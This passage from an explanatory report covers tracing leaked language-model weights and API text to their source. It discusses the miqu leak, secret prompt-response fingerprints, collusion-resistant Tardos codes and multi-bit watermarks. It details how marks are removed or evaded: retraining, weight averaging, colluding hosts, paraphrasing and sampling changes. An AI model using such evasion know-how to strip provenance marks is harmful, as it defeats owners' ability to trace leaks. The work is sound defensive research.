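The owner's download records can also narrow the list of possible sources, because they show what each recipient took, which may be less than it was allowed to take. Anyone who first downloaded the files after the torrent appeared could not have been its source, and anyone who had only the smallest model could not have supplied the largest. If three of the ten recipients had downloaded the largest model by the day of the leak, each of those three would have a 0.3 chance of having supplied it, and the other seven would have none. The records would not distinguish among the three, whose copies are identical.

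### The Mistral model called miqu

In January 2024 a user called "miqudev" uploaded the model miqu-1-70b to Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. It also circulated on 4chan. It did well on benchmarks, and users began to suspect it came from Mistral. Some thought the company had leaked it deliberately, since it was known for releasing models with little or no announcement.

Arthur Mensch, Mistral's chief executive, ended the speculation with a post on X. VentureBeat reported that he blamed "an over-enthusiastic employee of one of our early access customers" and called the leaked copy "quantised (and watermarked)". Quantising a model means storing its weights with fewer digits, which makes it smaller and cheaper to run. According to The Decoder, Mensch said the leaked model was an old one that Mistral had built from Meta's Llama 2, the successor to LLaMA.

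Mensch did not specify how many recipients had the model. He said that Mistral had made it to start work quickly with "a few selected customers", but also that the company had distributed it "quite openly". He did not name the customer or the employee.

Mensch didn't say in the post that Mistral found its watermark in the file and used it to identify the customer. If every copy carried the same watermark, then with, say, four customers and p at 0.1, each customer would have a guilt score of about 0.23. A watermark could have identified one customer only if it differed from copy to copy, and in the passages VentureBeat quotes, Mensch doesn't say whether Mistral used such watermarks.

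Mistral could have learned the source in other ways. The employee may have confessed, or the customer may have reported the leak. Mistral may have sent this quantised version to only one customer, or recognised something about the account that uploaded it. Mensch was in a good position to know, but he also had a reason to deny the rumour that his company had leaked the model itself. His statement is decent evidence that an early-access customer was the source, but we can't use it to judge how well any tracing method works.

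Mistral's response was much milder than Meta's. In *Might consider attribution*, a proposed change to the leaked model's Hugging Face page, Mensch did little more than suggest that the uploader give credit. One commenter pointed out that Mistral had let the model stay up.

Another user asked whether the leaker had quantised the model to remove the watermark. A third answered that Mistral had given partners a quantised version, and that this was the file that leaked. If so, the mark must already have been in the file, and the leaker may have passed it on unchanged. By then other users had converted the weights back to a higher-precision format, which they could train further. An owner that relies on a mark in the weights needs the mark to survive such changes, because the copy it finds may not be the one that first leaked.

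### Who holds the weights

An API customer would not have appeared on either list of suspects. It never held any of the leaked files, so its guilt score is 0, no matter how many prompts it sent or how suspicious its account looks. A customer can steal the weights by breaking into the provider's servers, but then it is an intruder, and its API traffic may have nothing to do with the theft.

The realistic suspects are the owner's staff, companies that host the model, partners licensed to run it, and intruders who got in through any of these. Hosting companies and partners are recipients under the 2009 method. Staff and intruders aren't, so the formula counts them all in p, which can't be treated as negligible, and the method doesn't help the owner choose among them.

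Access logs are more useful here because they can record which credentials opened the weight files, from which machine, and how much data left the network afterwards. Large files take time to move. Presser downloaded all four LLaMA models, about 230 gigabytes, in 19 minutes at roughly 200 megabytes per second. At that speed a three-terabyte file would take about four hours. A thief could copy it more slowly to avoid attention, but would need access for longer.

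Logs have the same weakness as API accounts because they record which credentials were used, not who used them. In an intrusion at Mistral in May 2026, a hacking group called TeamPCP had tampered with a software package so that it installed a program for stealing developers' passwords and access keys, according to TechRadar's *Hackers threaten to leak Mistral files online*. An intruder who uses a stolen key appears in the logs as the developer it belongs to.

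TeamPCP put the stolen data up for sale for up to $25,000. OECD's *Mistral AI Source Code Stolen in Major Data Breach* (2026) lists 450 repositories of source code and training data. Mistral confirmed a breach but said its core code repositories were not affected. Neither account reports stolen weights, and the five gigabytes on offer could not have held a large model. At two bytes per parameter, they would hold 2.5 billion parameters, about a third as many as the smallest LLaMA model has.

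Outsiders can also reach a model without obtaining its weights. Fortune (2026), citing Bloomberg, reported in April that members of a private chat group had used Anthropic's Mythos model without permission. One member was an Anthropic contractor or worked for one, which helped the group get in, and the group guessed the model's location from information that had leaked earlier. The contractor would be an obvious person to investigate, but the report describes people using the model, not copying its weights. A search for leaks or thefts of weights in 2025 and 2026 found none with a named source.

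Some customers receive the weights themselves. According to Contrary Research, Mistral sells models that businesses can run on their own hardware, which a bank or government department may want in order to keep its data on its own premises. An early-access customer may get the weights before the provider has a finished service, as happened with miqu. A provider may also fine-tune a model (train it further) on a customer's own examples and deliver the resulting weights.

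In the last case, the copies differ without being marked because each customer's model was fine-tuned on different data. A leaked copy that matches one customer's model therefore points to that customer or to the provider. When all customers receive the same standard model, their copies are identical. If the owner wants to tell from the weights whose copy leaked, it has to make the copies different before sending them out.

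## Weight copies that each carry a different fingerprint

Suppose an owner licenses its model to ten hosting companies, each of which may run it only for agreed customers. Later a public service appears whose answers closely resemble the model's, and the owner suspects the service is running one of the ten copies. The owner can send the service prompts but can't see its weights. To trace the copy, the owner needs each copy to respond differently to certain prompts that other people don't know.

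Nasery and colleagues use secret prompt-response pairs, which can distinguish the copies if each copy gets its own set. They call the prompt a key, and the response is one the model would rarely give on its own.

### Unlikely answers to ordinary prompts

A host could avoid detection by blocking prompts that look like tests. Some earlier methods used strings of random words as keys, which are easy to filter out. Nasery and colleagues make their keys look like normal text. They pick a common English word, ask a language model for a sentence that starts with it, and use a key of 16 tokens.

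The response is harder to choose. If it is the model's usual continuation, every copy will give it. If it is a random word, the model has to change a lot to learn it, and its general quality suffers. The method, called Perinucleus sampling, looks for something in between:

1. The original model assigns a probability to every possible next token after the key.
2. The owner ranks the tokens and sets aside the most probable ones, until their probabilities add up to at least 0.8.
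3. The owner picks the response at random from the next three tokens on the list.

One key is "Proteins are the building blocks of life, and they play a vital role". Its response begins with "as", where "in" would be more usual. Such responses make sense, but the original model assigned them an average probability of only 0.014.

The owner then trains the model to give these responses. To protect the model's quality, Nasery and colleagues pull the weights part of the way back towards their original values after each training step, and mix text that the original model wrote into the training data. When they trained a Llama model with 8 billion parameters on 1,024 pairs this way, it averaged 61.1 on six standard benchmarks, compared with 43.5 when the responses were random and the training had neither safeguard.

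The model can also hold far more pairs this way. Its quality fell sharply beyond 256 pairs with natural keys and random responses, but it held 24,576 pairs with the new responses without a significant drop.

### Questioning the suspect service

To test the service, the owner sends it the keys and counts how many responses match. A model that never saw the pairs will match a few by chance. Because the owner chose each response at random from three candidates, such a model has at most a one-in-three chance of matching it. For M keys and a threshold of m matches, with m above M/3, Nasery and colleagues derive a limit on the false-match rate:

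False-match rate ≤ exp(−2(m − M/3)²/M)

With 100 keys and a threshold of 60 matches, the rate is at most about 7 in 10 million. The true rate should be much lower, since most of the unmarked models checked gave the chosen responses a probability well below 0.1.

In the 2009 method's terms, each pair is a planted object, and the leaked set S contains the pairs for which the service gives the trained response. Conditions for the method are much better here than they were with customer records. If each pair went to only one host, |Vₜ| is 1, and the guess probability p is close to zero. With p at 0.014, a single matching pair gives its host a guilt score of 0.986.

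But the guilt score gives too many innocent hosts a high score here. Suppose each of the ten hosts has 100 pairs of its own, and the service runs host 4's copy and samples its responses at random. For each innocent host, the service will match an average of 1.4 pairs by chance, and has a 76 per cent chance of matching at least one. About seven of the nine innocent hosts would therefore score 0.986 or more, because the formula doesn't account for the 98 or 99 pairs per host that were not matched.

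Counting the matches solves this problem. Host 4 might have 60 matches out of 100, while an innocent host would have ten or more less than twice in a million tests. If the service always gives its most probable token, chance matches should almost disappear, because the chosen response was never the original model's most probable one.

Nasery and colleagues assume that a pair may become useless after one test. Showing other people a match can reveal the key, and hosts can then block it. An owner who expects several disputes therefore needs a stock of unused pairs for each copy.

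### What survives changes to the model

Hosts often train a model further for ordinary business reasons, and this can erase some pairs. When Nasery and colleagues trained their marked Llama model on Alpaca, a public collection of instructions and answers, 77 per cent of 1,024 pairs survived. With 8,192 pairs, more than 60 per cent survived, a lower share but a much larger number. The safeguards that protect quality reduce survival, since 97 per cent of the 1,024 pairs survived without them.

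The pairs also partly survived merging, which averages the weights of two models. When the marked model and an unmarked one counted equally in the average, at least 61 per cent of the pairs still worked. A system prompt, a standing instruction the host adds before every user's message, cut the share of correct responses from 99 to 55 per cent. Training the model on the pairs with a variety of system prompts brought it back to about 98 per cent.

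Gloaguen, Staab and colleagues (2025) got much worse results with the same method in *LLM Fingerprinting via Semantically Conditioned Watermarks*. They put up to 1,024 pairs into three models and checked whether enough pairs still worked to identify the model. Changes to the sampling temperature made no difference. But after further training, the test failed completely in 17 of 18 combinations of model and training method. It also failed on all three models after pruning removed half of their weights, and on two of the three with ordinary system prompts.

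These results are hard to reconcile. A model that retains 77 per cent of its pairs should pass any sensible threshold, yet Gloaguen and colleagues detected no fingerprints after training on the same Alpaca data. One possible reason is that they used instruction-tuned models, while Nasery and colleagues measured survival on a base model. Both groups were also promoting their own methods.

The rival method trains a text watermark into the model, but only for one kind of prompt, such as prompts in French. The owner sends 1,000 French prompts and looks for the watermark in all the answers together, so each answer needs to carry only a weak trace. The watermark survived every change that Gloaguen and colleagues tried, but they tested it as proof of which model a service runs, not as a way to distinguish hosts. An owner could presumably give each copy a different watermark key, but that would need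 its own tests, including tests against collusion.

In *EverTracer*, Xu, Han and Xing (2025) describe a general trade-off between making secret pairs hard to notice and making them hard to remove. Pairs with rare words survive changes to the model relatively well but look suspicious, while the model forgets natural pairs more easily. Their alternative also identifies only the model.

Sixty matches out of 100 are therefore strong evidence that the service is running host 4's copy. Finding no matches is much weaker evidence that it isn't, because the service might have erased the fingerprint by training the model further.

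### Hosts that pool their copies

Like planted records, pairs unique to one copy are vulnerable to collusion. Two hosts can run both copies on each prompt. Where the responses differ, they can return one that hides the source or refuse to answer.

The remedy is again to let copies share marks. Nasery and colleagues assign each pair to each copy independently with probability r, so some pairs will be in every colluder's copy. To trace the service, the owner sends it all the keys. Each matching response adds one point to every copy that carries that pair, and the owner accuses the copy with the most points.

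The main experiment used 2,048 copies, with three colluding hosts and r set to 0.243. The owner identified a colluder almost every time once there were more than 2,048 pairs in total, or about 500 in each copy. This held whether the colluders used majority voting, minority voting, refusal whenever the copies disagreed, or a strategy designed to be as effective as possible.

Identifying colluders requires many pairs. By a rough calculation, three colluders' copies have about 2,048 × 0.243³, or 29, pairs in common. If their service refuses to answer whenever the copies disagree, each colluder still gets 29 points, while an innocent copy gets about 7. With only 256 pairs, they would have about four in common, and about seven innocent copies would carry all four by chance, so the owner could not tell those seven from the colluders.

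Sharing pairs makes the guilt score much less useful, even without collusion. Each pair is now in about 498 of the 2,048 copies, so a match implicates hundreds of hosts. If the service runs one copy unchanged, that copy matches on about 498 pairs and gets a guilt score of 0.63, while an innocent copy carries about 121 of the same pairs and gets 0.21. The ranking is right, but the scores together imply more than 400 guilty hosts. The error again comes from the independence assumption, since all the pairs came from one file. The simple count works better here because only one copy carries all 498 pairs, and every other copy lacks about three quarters of them.

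Nasery and colleagues also prove a guarantee. For N copies and at most c colluders, the owner identifies at least one colluder with probability 1 − δ if the total number of pairs is of the order of

2ᶜ · cᶜ⁺¹ · log(N/δ)

The bound grows only logarithmically with the number of copies, but going from three colluders to five multiplies it by about 770. Nasery and colleagues consider this increase acceptable because a coalition of five has to run five models for every prompt, which makes its service five times as expensive.

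That argument only covers colluders who keep their copies separate. If they average the weights into one model, running it takes no more compute than running one of the originals. The guarantee also assumes that the service gives a response whenever all the colluders' copies agree on it. This assumption fails if the service filters its answers or has trained the copies until they forget shared pairs. Nasery and colleagues leave the combination of further training and collusion to future work.

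The guarantee covers identifying only one colluder, so the other suspects may also be guilty. Because the rule selects the best match, it always selects a host, even if the service runs an unrelated model. The owner therefore first needs enough matches to establish that the model is its own.

### Codes designed for collusion

Cryptographers studied this problem for copies of films, documents and other digital works long before language models existed. They treat the marks in each copy as a string of 0s and 1s. Here, a 1 could mean that the copy carries a certain pair. The guarantee above relies on a version of the marking assumption, which is that colluders can change only the positions where their strings differ.

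According to *On the Saddle-point Solution and the Large-Coalition Asymptotics of Fingerprinting Games* (2010), Dan Boneh and James Shaw proved that no fixed code of 0s and 1s can trace colluders without risk of error. The owner therefore has to assign the marks partly at random, keep the random choices secret, and accept a small chance of error. Some fixed codes work if each position can take many values, but the one that *Tardos fingerprinting is better than we thought* describes is impractical because it needs almost as many values as it has positions.

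Boneh and Shaw's own random code uses the blocks of marks that Yilmaz and Ayday borrowed for genetic data. In 2003 Gábor Tardos published a much shorter one in *Optimal probabilistic fingerprint codes*, whose abstract puts the length of the earlier code at roughly the square of the new one. If c is the largest number of colluders the owner wants to resist, and ε is the chance of accusing a given innocent recipient, Tardos's original length is

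m = 100 · c² · ⌈ln(1/ε)⌉

where the brackets mean rounding up to a whole number. For three colluders and ε = 10⁻⁹, the logarithm is 20.7, which rounds up to 21. The code therefore needs 100 × 9 × 21 = 18,900 positions. With 1,000 recipients, the chance of accusing any innocent one is then at most one in a million.

For each position in the code, the owner draws a secret probability, usually close to 0 or 1. Each copy then gets a 1 at that position with that probability, independently of the other copies. When the owner finds a leaked copy, they score each recipient on the positions where the leaked copy has a 1. At a position with probability 0.1, a recipient whose copy also has a 1 gains √(0.9/0.1), or 3 points, and a recipient with a 0 loses √(0.1/0.9), or a third of a point. Sharing a rare 1 therefore raises a recipient's score more than sharing a common one.

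An innocent recipient gains 3 points one time in ten and loses a third of a point nine times in ten, for an average of zero. The average is also zero at every other probability. The colluders can't change this, because they have never seen the innocent recipient's marks and can't adapt the leaked copy to them. Their own scores rise because everything in the leaked copy has to come from one of their strings. The owner accuses anyone whose score is above a threshold that innocent recipients almost never reach. Unlike under the best-match rule, the owner may accuse nobody.

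Skoric, Katzenbeisser and Celik (2007) shortened the code in *Symmetric Tardos fingerprinting codes for arbitrary alphabet sizes*. They count the positions with a 0 as well as those with a 1, and need a length of about π²c² ln(n/η), where c is the number of colluders, n the number of recipients and η the chance of accusing any innocent recipient. For three colluders, 1,000 recipients and an η of one in a million, that is about 1,840 positions, a tenth of the original length.

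Judging by the proven bounds, Tardos's code also handles large coalitions better than a single assignment probability does. Its length is proportional to c², where c is the number of colluders, so going from three colluders to five makes it less than three times as long. When every pair has the same modest chance of being in a copy, very few are in all five colluders' copies. Tardos's varying probabilities ensure that some marks are in almost every copy, so even a large coalition can't detect them.

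A language model may have room for such a code. On average, half of the 18,900 positions would be 1s, so each copy would need about 9,450 pairs, well below the 24,576 that the Llama model held. But further training erases pairs, including those that all colluders share, which violates the marking assumption. Innocent recipients would still be protected, because their protection doesn't depend on how the leaked copy was made, but the owner might no longer catch anyone.

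### Averaging the weights

In *Efficient, Robust, and Anti-Collusion Fingerprinting of Image Diffusion Models*, Fei, Dai and colleagues (2026) point out that averaging copies takes almost no computing power and leaves the model working well. With existing fingerprints for image generators, the averaged model may match no registered user, or may match an innocent one. The second outcome is worse for an owner who relies on the best match.

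*Plug-and-Play Multi-Licensee Robust Watermarking for Mixture-of-Experts LLMs* (Liu, Shin and Wang, 2026) describes a fingerprint that an owner can still read after copies are averaged together. A mixture-of-experts model contains many small networks, called experts, and a router that sends each token to only a few of them. Each licensee's copy gets a codeword, which in the standard version has 16 positions, each holding one of four symbols. Each position has its own secret trigger, and each symbol has an assigned expert. When a prompt starts with the trigger for position 5, the router sends the last token to the expert assigned to the symbol at position 5 in that copy's codeword.

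The owner doesn't have to train each copy separately. Liu and colleagues train 64 small additions to the weights, one for each symbol at each position, and then add the 16 that spell a copy's codeword to the original model. The 64 additions allow about 4.3 billion codewords. For the smallest of their five models, the training took 1.3 hours on one graphics processor, and each new copy took 0.6 seconds to assemble. The additions can interfere with each other, so the training also uses them in random combinations. Without this step, the owner could read only 25 of 50 codewords correctly.

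With access to the weights, the owner identified every unmodified copy, even among 10,000 licensees. With text answers alone, the owner recovered 234 of 240 codewords in full, using 128 prompts per copy. When the API also revealed the probabilities of possible first tokens, the owner recovered 239 of 240 with 256 prompts. In both of these cases, the owner compares the answers with those expected from candidate copies and chooses the codeword that fits best.

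The copies kept 96.9 per cent of the original models' accuracy on average, although one model fell from 45.7 to 38.3 per cent on a reading test. The fingerprint largely survived further training and moderate compression. Removing many rarely used experts damaged readings that relied on triggers, but the owner could still recover the codewords from the weights. The triggers may be a weak point because they consist of odd punctuation or invented words, which a service could learn to block. Liu and colleagues did not test such a service.

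To trace a model made by averaging several copies, the owner needs its weights. If three licensees average their models, and at some position two have symbol 2 and the third has symbol 0, the averaged weights contain two thirds of the addition for symbol 2 and one third of the addition for symbol 0. The owner can read these shares at every position and look for a group of licensees that would produce them.

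How well this works depends on the length of the codeword and the number of licensees. The table gives the largest coalition for which the owner named every member in every trial:

| Codeword | 100 licensees | 1,000 licensees | 10,000 licensees |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 positions, 4 symbols | 5 | 2 | 0 |
| 16 positions, 4 symbols | 20 | 8 | 5 |
| 32 positions, 4 symbols | 64 | 16 | 8 |
| 12 positions, 16 symbols | 64 | 50 | 20 |

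All five models gave identical results, which suggests that the limit comes from the code, not the models. The zero in the first row arises because the code allows too few distinct averages. Ten thousand licensees can form almost 50 million pairs. Two averaged copies can show ten different combinations of symbols at each position, so eight positions allow at most 100 million results. With this many pairs, some will produce exactly the same average, and Liu and colleagues have the owner accuse nobody when the evidence is ambiguous.

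Liu and colleagues draw their codewords much as Tardos does, but they use only sixteen positions where Tardos uses thousands. Their tracing works because plain averaging preserves an exact tally of the colluders' symbols. Tardos's guarantee covers any choice the colluders make where their copies differ, and it limits the chance of a false accusation. The results in the table have neither assurance, so they may not hold if colluders combine their copies in a less regular way.

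*ZK-Trace* (Karim, Raichur and colleagues, 2026) puts a Tardos code into model weights and calculates the risk of false accusations. The models are small classifiers, including one that recognises interference with satellite navigation. Each of ten simulated monitoring stations gets a copy with 512 secret marks. The owner accuses a station only if the chance of naming any innocent station, calculated for that particular leaked copy, is at most 1 in 1,000. If a high score fails this check, the owner treats it only as a lead.

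Under this rule, the owner traced all 160 single copies and 712 of 720 averages of two copies, and never named an innocent station. These results are good, but they cover ten recipients and models far smaller than a modern language model. Reading errors also require a longer code. By the paper's estimate, the owner needs about twice as many marks if 15 per cent of them flip at random.

Fei and colleagues instead try to make averaging pointless by rearranging part of an image generator's weights differently for each user, without changing its output. The rearranged weights no longer correspond across copies, so averaging them produces a bad model. In one test with two colluders, a standard measure of how far generated images differ from real ones rose from 23 to 79. This may deter colluders, but it identifies them only if the fingerprint survives in the damaged model.

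### False claims and framed hosts

Someone could falsely claim another company's model by searching it for prompts that already produce odd responses, then presenting those prompts and responses as secret pairs. Nasery and colleagues can prevent this by using a cryptographic function to derive each response from the key and a secret number, so that nobody can invent valid pairs afterwards. Gloaguen and colleagues mention that a person could also make a false claim by training their own mark into someone else's model. They expect a court to ask for further evidence of ownership, such as training records or electricity bills.

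For a host accused of a leak, the greater danger is still an owner that made a mistake or is lying. Karim and colleagues have the owner commit in advance to a list of marks that it can't alter later, so it can't reassign marks after a leak. But they acknowledge that their system can't distinguish a leak by a host from a leak of the same copy by the server that issued it. If an employee of the owner leaks host 4's copy, all the marks will point to host 4.

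Fingerprints in weights also do little to trace someone who trains a new model on a copy's answers. In Karim and colleagues' tests, distillation removed every weight mark they tried. A mark they placed in the model's internal features usually survived if the student was trained to match those features, but disappeared if it was trained only on the outputs. An API customer normally sees only the outputs, so an owner who wants to trace a customer's distilled model has to mark the text.

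## API text that identifies the user who received it

Tracing text is easier than tracing a model trained on it. If a data set of prompts and answers appears on a public website and a model's owner recognises the style of its own model, its records of what it sent to whom may be enough to identify one account, even without a mark in the text.

### Matching answers to the log

Long answers are almost always unique. The model picks each token at random from several candidates, so two customers who send the same prompt usually get different answers. If an answer has 50 tokens, each chosen from two equally likely candidates, a second customer who sends the same prompt has a 2⁻⁵⁰ chance of getting the same answer, or about 1 in 10¹⁵. Even if a billion other customers sent that prompt, the chance that any of them got the same answer would be about one in a million.

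The owner can run the leaked answer through its own model instead of assuming one bit per token. Multiplying the token probabilities gives the chance that another request with the same prompt and settings would produce the same answer.

These conditions suit the 2009 method well. Each answer works like a planted object, with one holder and a guess probability p close to zero, so a single match gives that holder a guilt score close to 1. Unlike planted records, these answers are what the customer wanted, so the customer cannot delete them without losing useful data.

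Pooling answers doesn't hide the accounts either. If a data set combines answers from 30 accounts, the log still links each answer to the account that received it, so all 30 can be identified.

In practice p is larger than 2⁻⁵⁰, because it also includes the chance that someone stole the answers from the provider's log. A thief would probably take thousands of answers at once, so 10,000 matches are only slightly better evidence against theft than ten.

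*Ideal Attribution and Faithful Watermarks for Language Models* (2025) bases its theory of attribution on a similar record, a ledger of every prompt and response. Its definitions concern whether a text came from the provider's model. To trace a text to a customer, the provider also has to store the customer's account with each entry.

### Where the log fails

Many customers may receive the same short or predictable answer. Suppose 1,000 customers ask the same question, and the answer involves only five choices, each between two equally likely words. Each customer will share an answer with about 31 others, so each has a guilt score of about 0.03. Customers can also turn off random sampling by setting the temperature to zero. The model then always picks the most probable token, so customers who send the same prompt should get the same answer.

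Answers that many accounts received can still identify one account when enough of them leak. If 10,000 short answers leak and only one account received all of them, that account is the obvious suspect, even though dozens of accounts received each answer. As with the fingerprinted weights, the owner learns more by counting each account's matches than by calculating guilt scores.

Rewriting is a more serious problem because an exact search won't find the rewritten text. The owner can search for stored answers with similar content, but a match is weaker evidence because different customers often receive similar content. The owner may still recognise a rewritten answer to an unusual prompt, but probably not a rewritten summary of a famous novel.

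The provider also can't search outputs it didn't keep. A customer's contract may forbid storing them, or the provider may have deleted them before anyone discovered the leak. If the real source's outputs are missing from the log, any matches for a short answer will come from innocent customers.

The European Commission's *Technical Solutions for Marking and Detecting AI-Generated Text Content* (2026) lists logging as one of five approaches, alongside watermarking, structural marking, metadata and detectors for AI-written text. Watermarking suits an owner whose log is incomplete because it doesn't require a stored copy of the text.

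### How a secret key changes word choice

In a 2023 design by Kirchenbauer and colleagues, which Park, Lee and colleagues describe in *WeaveMark* (2026), the secret key and the preceding tokens divide the vocabulary into a green list and a red list. The division changes at every step. The model gives green tokens a small boost, so marked text contains more of them than chance would produce. If G of a text's T tokens are green, and γ is the share of the vocabulary on the green list, the test statistic is

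z = (G − γT) / √(γ(1 − γ)T)

An unmarked passage of 200 tokens has about 100 green tokens if the green list covers half the vocabulary. A passage of the same length with 130 green tokens has a z-score of 4.2, which fewer than one in 50,000 unmarked passages would reach.

The boost slightly distorts the model's choices. The Gumbel-max method, which *TextSeal* builds on, avoids this. The key and the preceding tokens give every candidate token v a number Rᵥ between 0 and 1. If the model assigns that token probability pᵥ, the method picks the token with the largest value of

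Rᵥ^(1/pᵥ)

Suppose "overcast" and "grey" each have probability 0.5, and their numbers are 0.9 and 0.6. Squaring the numbers gives 0.81 and 0.36, so the model writes "overcast". A word with probability 0.01 and the same number, 0.9, would get 0.9¹⁰⁰, or about 0.00003, and would almost certainly lose. Averaged over all possible keys, each token is chosen with exactly the probability the model assigned it.

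To test a passage, the owner recomputes the number R for each token and adds up −ln(1 − R). Unmarked text scores 1 per token on average. Marked text scores higher because the method favours tokens with a large R. For 200 tokens with one bit of randomness each, the formula in *TextSeal* gives an average total of at least 289 instead of 200, which is more than six standard deviations higher. The watermark is readable because of the same randomness that makes an answer unique in the log, so neither the watermark nor the log can identify who received a predictable answer.

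With a single key, Gumbel-max always gives the same answer to the same prompt, so two customers who send that prompt receive identical text. This removes the uniqueness that made the log useful for tracing. *TextSeal* restores some variety by switching at random between two keys. Google's SynthID-Text avoids the problem by choosing each token through a tournament among candidates.

### Marks that carry an account number

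The owner could give each account its own key and then test a leaked passage with every key. *Watermarking Language Models for Many Adaptive Users* (Cohen, Hoover and Schoenbach, 2024) rejects this for routine detection because it would be too slow for a service like ChatGPT, which reportedly had more than 180 million monthly users at the time. Each extra key also increases the chance of a false match.

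A multi-bit watermark writes an account number into the text in binary. Twenty bits are enough for about a million accounts, and 32 bits for 4.3 billion. In MPAC, an early scheme that Yoo, Ahn and Kwak released in 2023, the preceding tokens determine which part of the number the next token carries. In the simplest version, that part is a single bit, and its value determines which half of the vocabulary the model favours. To read the number, the owner takes a majority vote among the tokens that carry each bit.

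A single misread bit gives a different account's number. If the owner reads each bit correctly 99 per cent of the time, independently of the others, it reads a whole 20-bit number correctly only 82 per cent of the time. In Park and colleagues' tests on 200-token passages, MPAC recovered 66 per cent of 16-bit messages but only 7 per cent of 32-bit ones.

### Detect and Trace

Cohen and colleagues designed a watermarking scheme to withstand users who collude and who choose each prompt after seeing the answers to earlier ones. Its Detect procedure determines whether a passage carries the watermark, and its Trace procedure returns a list of accused users, which may be empty.

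The scheme combines an ordinary watermark with a collusion-secure code of the kind that can protect copies of weights:

1. The owner gives each user a codeword of L bits.
2. For each of the L positions, the owner creates two secret keys, one for a 0 and one for a 1.
3. The model writes its answer in blocks, each with enough randomness to hold a detectable watermark. For each block, the owner picks a position at random and uses the key for the user's bit at that position.
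4. To examine a passage, the owner tries all 2L keys. Detect gives a positive result if any key fits. Trace puts together the bits it can read and compares them with every user's codeword.

If the passage contains enough blocks, and they came from at most c colluding users, Trace identifies at least one of those users and no innocent one, except with negligible probability. This holds even if the colluders take blocks from many different answers, rearrange them and add their own text.

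The number of blocks needed is of the order of

c² · log²(c) · log(n) · λ

where n is the number of users and λ is a security parameter that determines how small the chance of failure is. Going from three colluders to five makes the requirement about six times as large. The formula gives only a rate of growth, and the constants are very large.

If users don't collude, 20 bits are enough to tell a million of them apart. Each block of text falls on a random bit position, so the owner needs about 336 blocks for a 99.9999% chance that every position gets at least one. If a block is 100 tokens long, that is about 33,600 tokens, which is a lot for one document but little for a data set.

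Protecting against three colluders with Tardos's original code would require 25,200 bits, which take about 600,000 blocks, or 60 million tokens. Cohen and colleagues use fewer blocks per bit by choosing a code that tolerates missing bits. If half the bits can be missing, a long codeword needs only about 0.7 blocks per bit, but this tolerance requires a longer codeword.

The guarantee also assumes that the underlying watermark is undetectable, meaning that nobody without the key can feasibly distinguish marked answers from unmarked ones. This may not hold in practice. If the watermark is detectable, colluders might learn to recognise blocks that carry the same bit and publish only those, and the proof then holds only if the passage includes nearly every block they ever received. Cohen and colleagues list Aaronson's 2022 design, from which Anthropic's method descends, among those that are not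 provably undetectable. They suspect that their scheme would still work reasonably well with such watermarks, but they haven't proved it.

The other condition is that the watermark survives the colluders' edits. Cohen and colleagues prove only one underlying watermark suitable, and it requires exact copies of the blocks, so the proof doesn't cover someone who rewrites every sentence.

### Capacity and rewriting

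Recent multi-bit watermarks are much better at carrying long messages. Park and colleagues add redundant bits to correct errors and let each token carry evidence about up to ten bits. They also give less weight to a bit that won by 100 votes to 99 than to one that won by 100 to 0. Their scheme recovered 89 per cent of messages in both tests, one with 32-bit messages in 200 tokens and the other with 64-bit messages in 500 tokens.

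Edits reduce these figures considerably. The table gives results for 16-bit messages in 200-token passages:

| Change to the text | Whole message recovered |
|---|---|
| None | 99% |
| 20% cut off | 98% |
| 10% of tokens replaced with synonyms | 82% |
| Summarised to half its length | 80% |
| Paraphrased by another model | 49% |
| Translated into French and back | 37% |

The paraphrasing result comes from a different language model than the other five results, and the paraphrasing tool was on a fairly light setting. Sixteen bits can distinguish only 65,536 accounts. With 32 bits, replacing a tenth of the tokens reduced recovery to 32 per cent.

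Gloaguen, Staab and colleagues (2026) obtained worse results in *Every Bit, Everywhere, All at Once*. They compared eight schemes with their own, in which every token carries evidence about every bit. They tested 32-bit messages in answers of roughly 300 tokens, with watermarks weak enough to leave the text's quality almost unchanged. After edits to 10 per cent of the words, almost no message survived intact under any scheme. Their own scheme still read 71 per cent of individual bits correctly, but this fell to 51 per cent, close to guessing, after GPT-5-mini paraphrased the text. They call robust multi-bit watermarking an open problem.

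The two sets of results are compatible. Gloaguen and colleagues used longer messages and a stronger paraphraser, and *WeaveMark* appeared four months after their paper. The newer *HiMark* (2026) also reports better recovery and robustness to paraphrasing. But a customer who wants to remove the mark can choose the paraphraser, so the tests with a capable modern model are more relevant.

Tests on single passages understate what the owner can recover from a leaked data set. If all the answers went to one account, they all carry the same number, so the owner can take a majority vote on each bit. With 71 per cent of bits correct in each answer and independent errors, a vote over 100 answers would almost always recover all 32 bits. With 51 per cent correct, the owner would need tens of thousands of answers, assuming the tiny excess over one half is real. Paraphrasing all the text may therefore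 not protect a customer who publishes a very large data set, though this would need to be tested.

Decoders can also produce false matches. Gloaguen and colleagues point out that most earlier decoders return a message from any text, including text with no watermark. Such a decoder would return an account number even for a human-written essay, and if every possible number belonged to a customer, the model's owner would accuse an innocent one.

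One remedy is to use some of the bits as a check. With 20 bits for the account and 12 for the check, unmarked text would pass the check about once in 4,096 times. Another is to test first whether the text is watermarked. Park and colleagues' scheme can reserve two of its ten layers for this test, but recovery of 32-bit messages then falls to 71 per cent.

### What providers have deployed

Anthropic's watermark, a version of SynthID-Text, shows that text came from Claude but doesn't identify the customer who received it. According to Anthropic's *How Claude marks AI-generated content*, the watermark now covers 19 models and applies worldwide, including to API text and to models available through Amazon, Google or Microsoft. On six older models, the mark may be unreliable if the customer changes the temperature or certain other sampling settings, so an API customer could weaken it without editing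 the text.

Google has watermarked Gemini's text since 2024, according to Every's *How Claude's Text Watermarks Work*. Park and colleagues classify Google's published SynthID-Text method as one designed only to detect a watermark, which suggests that the watermark doesn't contain an account number. Google's own service may still identify accounts, since a provider could use the same method with a different key for each one.

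OpenAI announced its text watermark, textGrain, in October 2026. Abu-Fadel (2026) reports in *OpenAI starts text watermarking in ChatGPT and Codex for EU users* that it covers eligible ChatGPT and Codex output in the European Union. API customers anywhere can opt in. A customer who plans to train a competing model on the answers has no reason to opt in, so the mark is nearly useless against distillation through the API. Southern (2026) adds in *OpenAI To Watermark ChatGPT Text In The EU, Opens API Opt-In* that editing weakened the mark in OpenAI's tests. It is unclear whether textGrain can distinguish accounts.

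All three companies could comply with the EU's rules without identifying any user. OpenAI's *Our approach to EU text provenance rules* describes the legal duty as making generated text identifiable in a machine-readable way. An owner that finds a data set of Claude answers can therefore use the watermark to confirm that they came from Claude, but needs the log to find the account that received them.

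### The privacy objection

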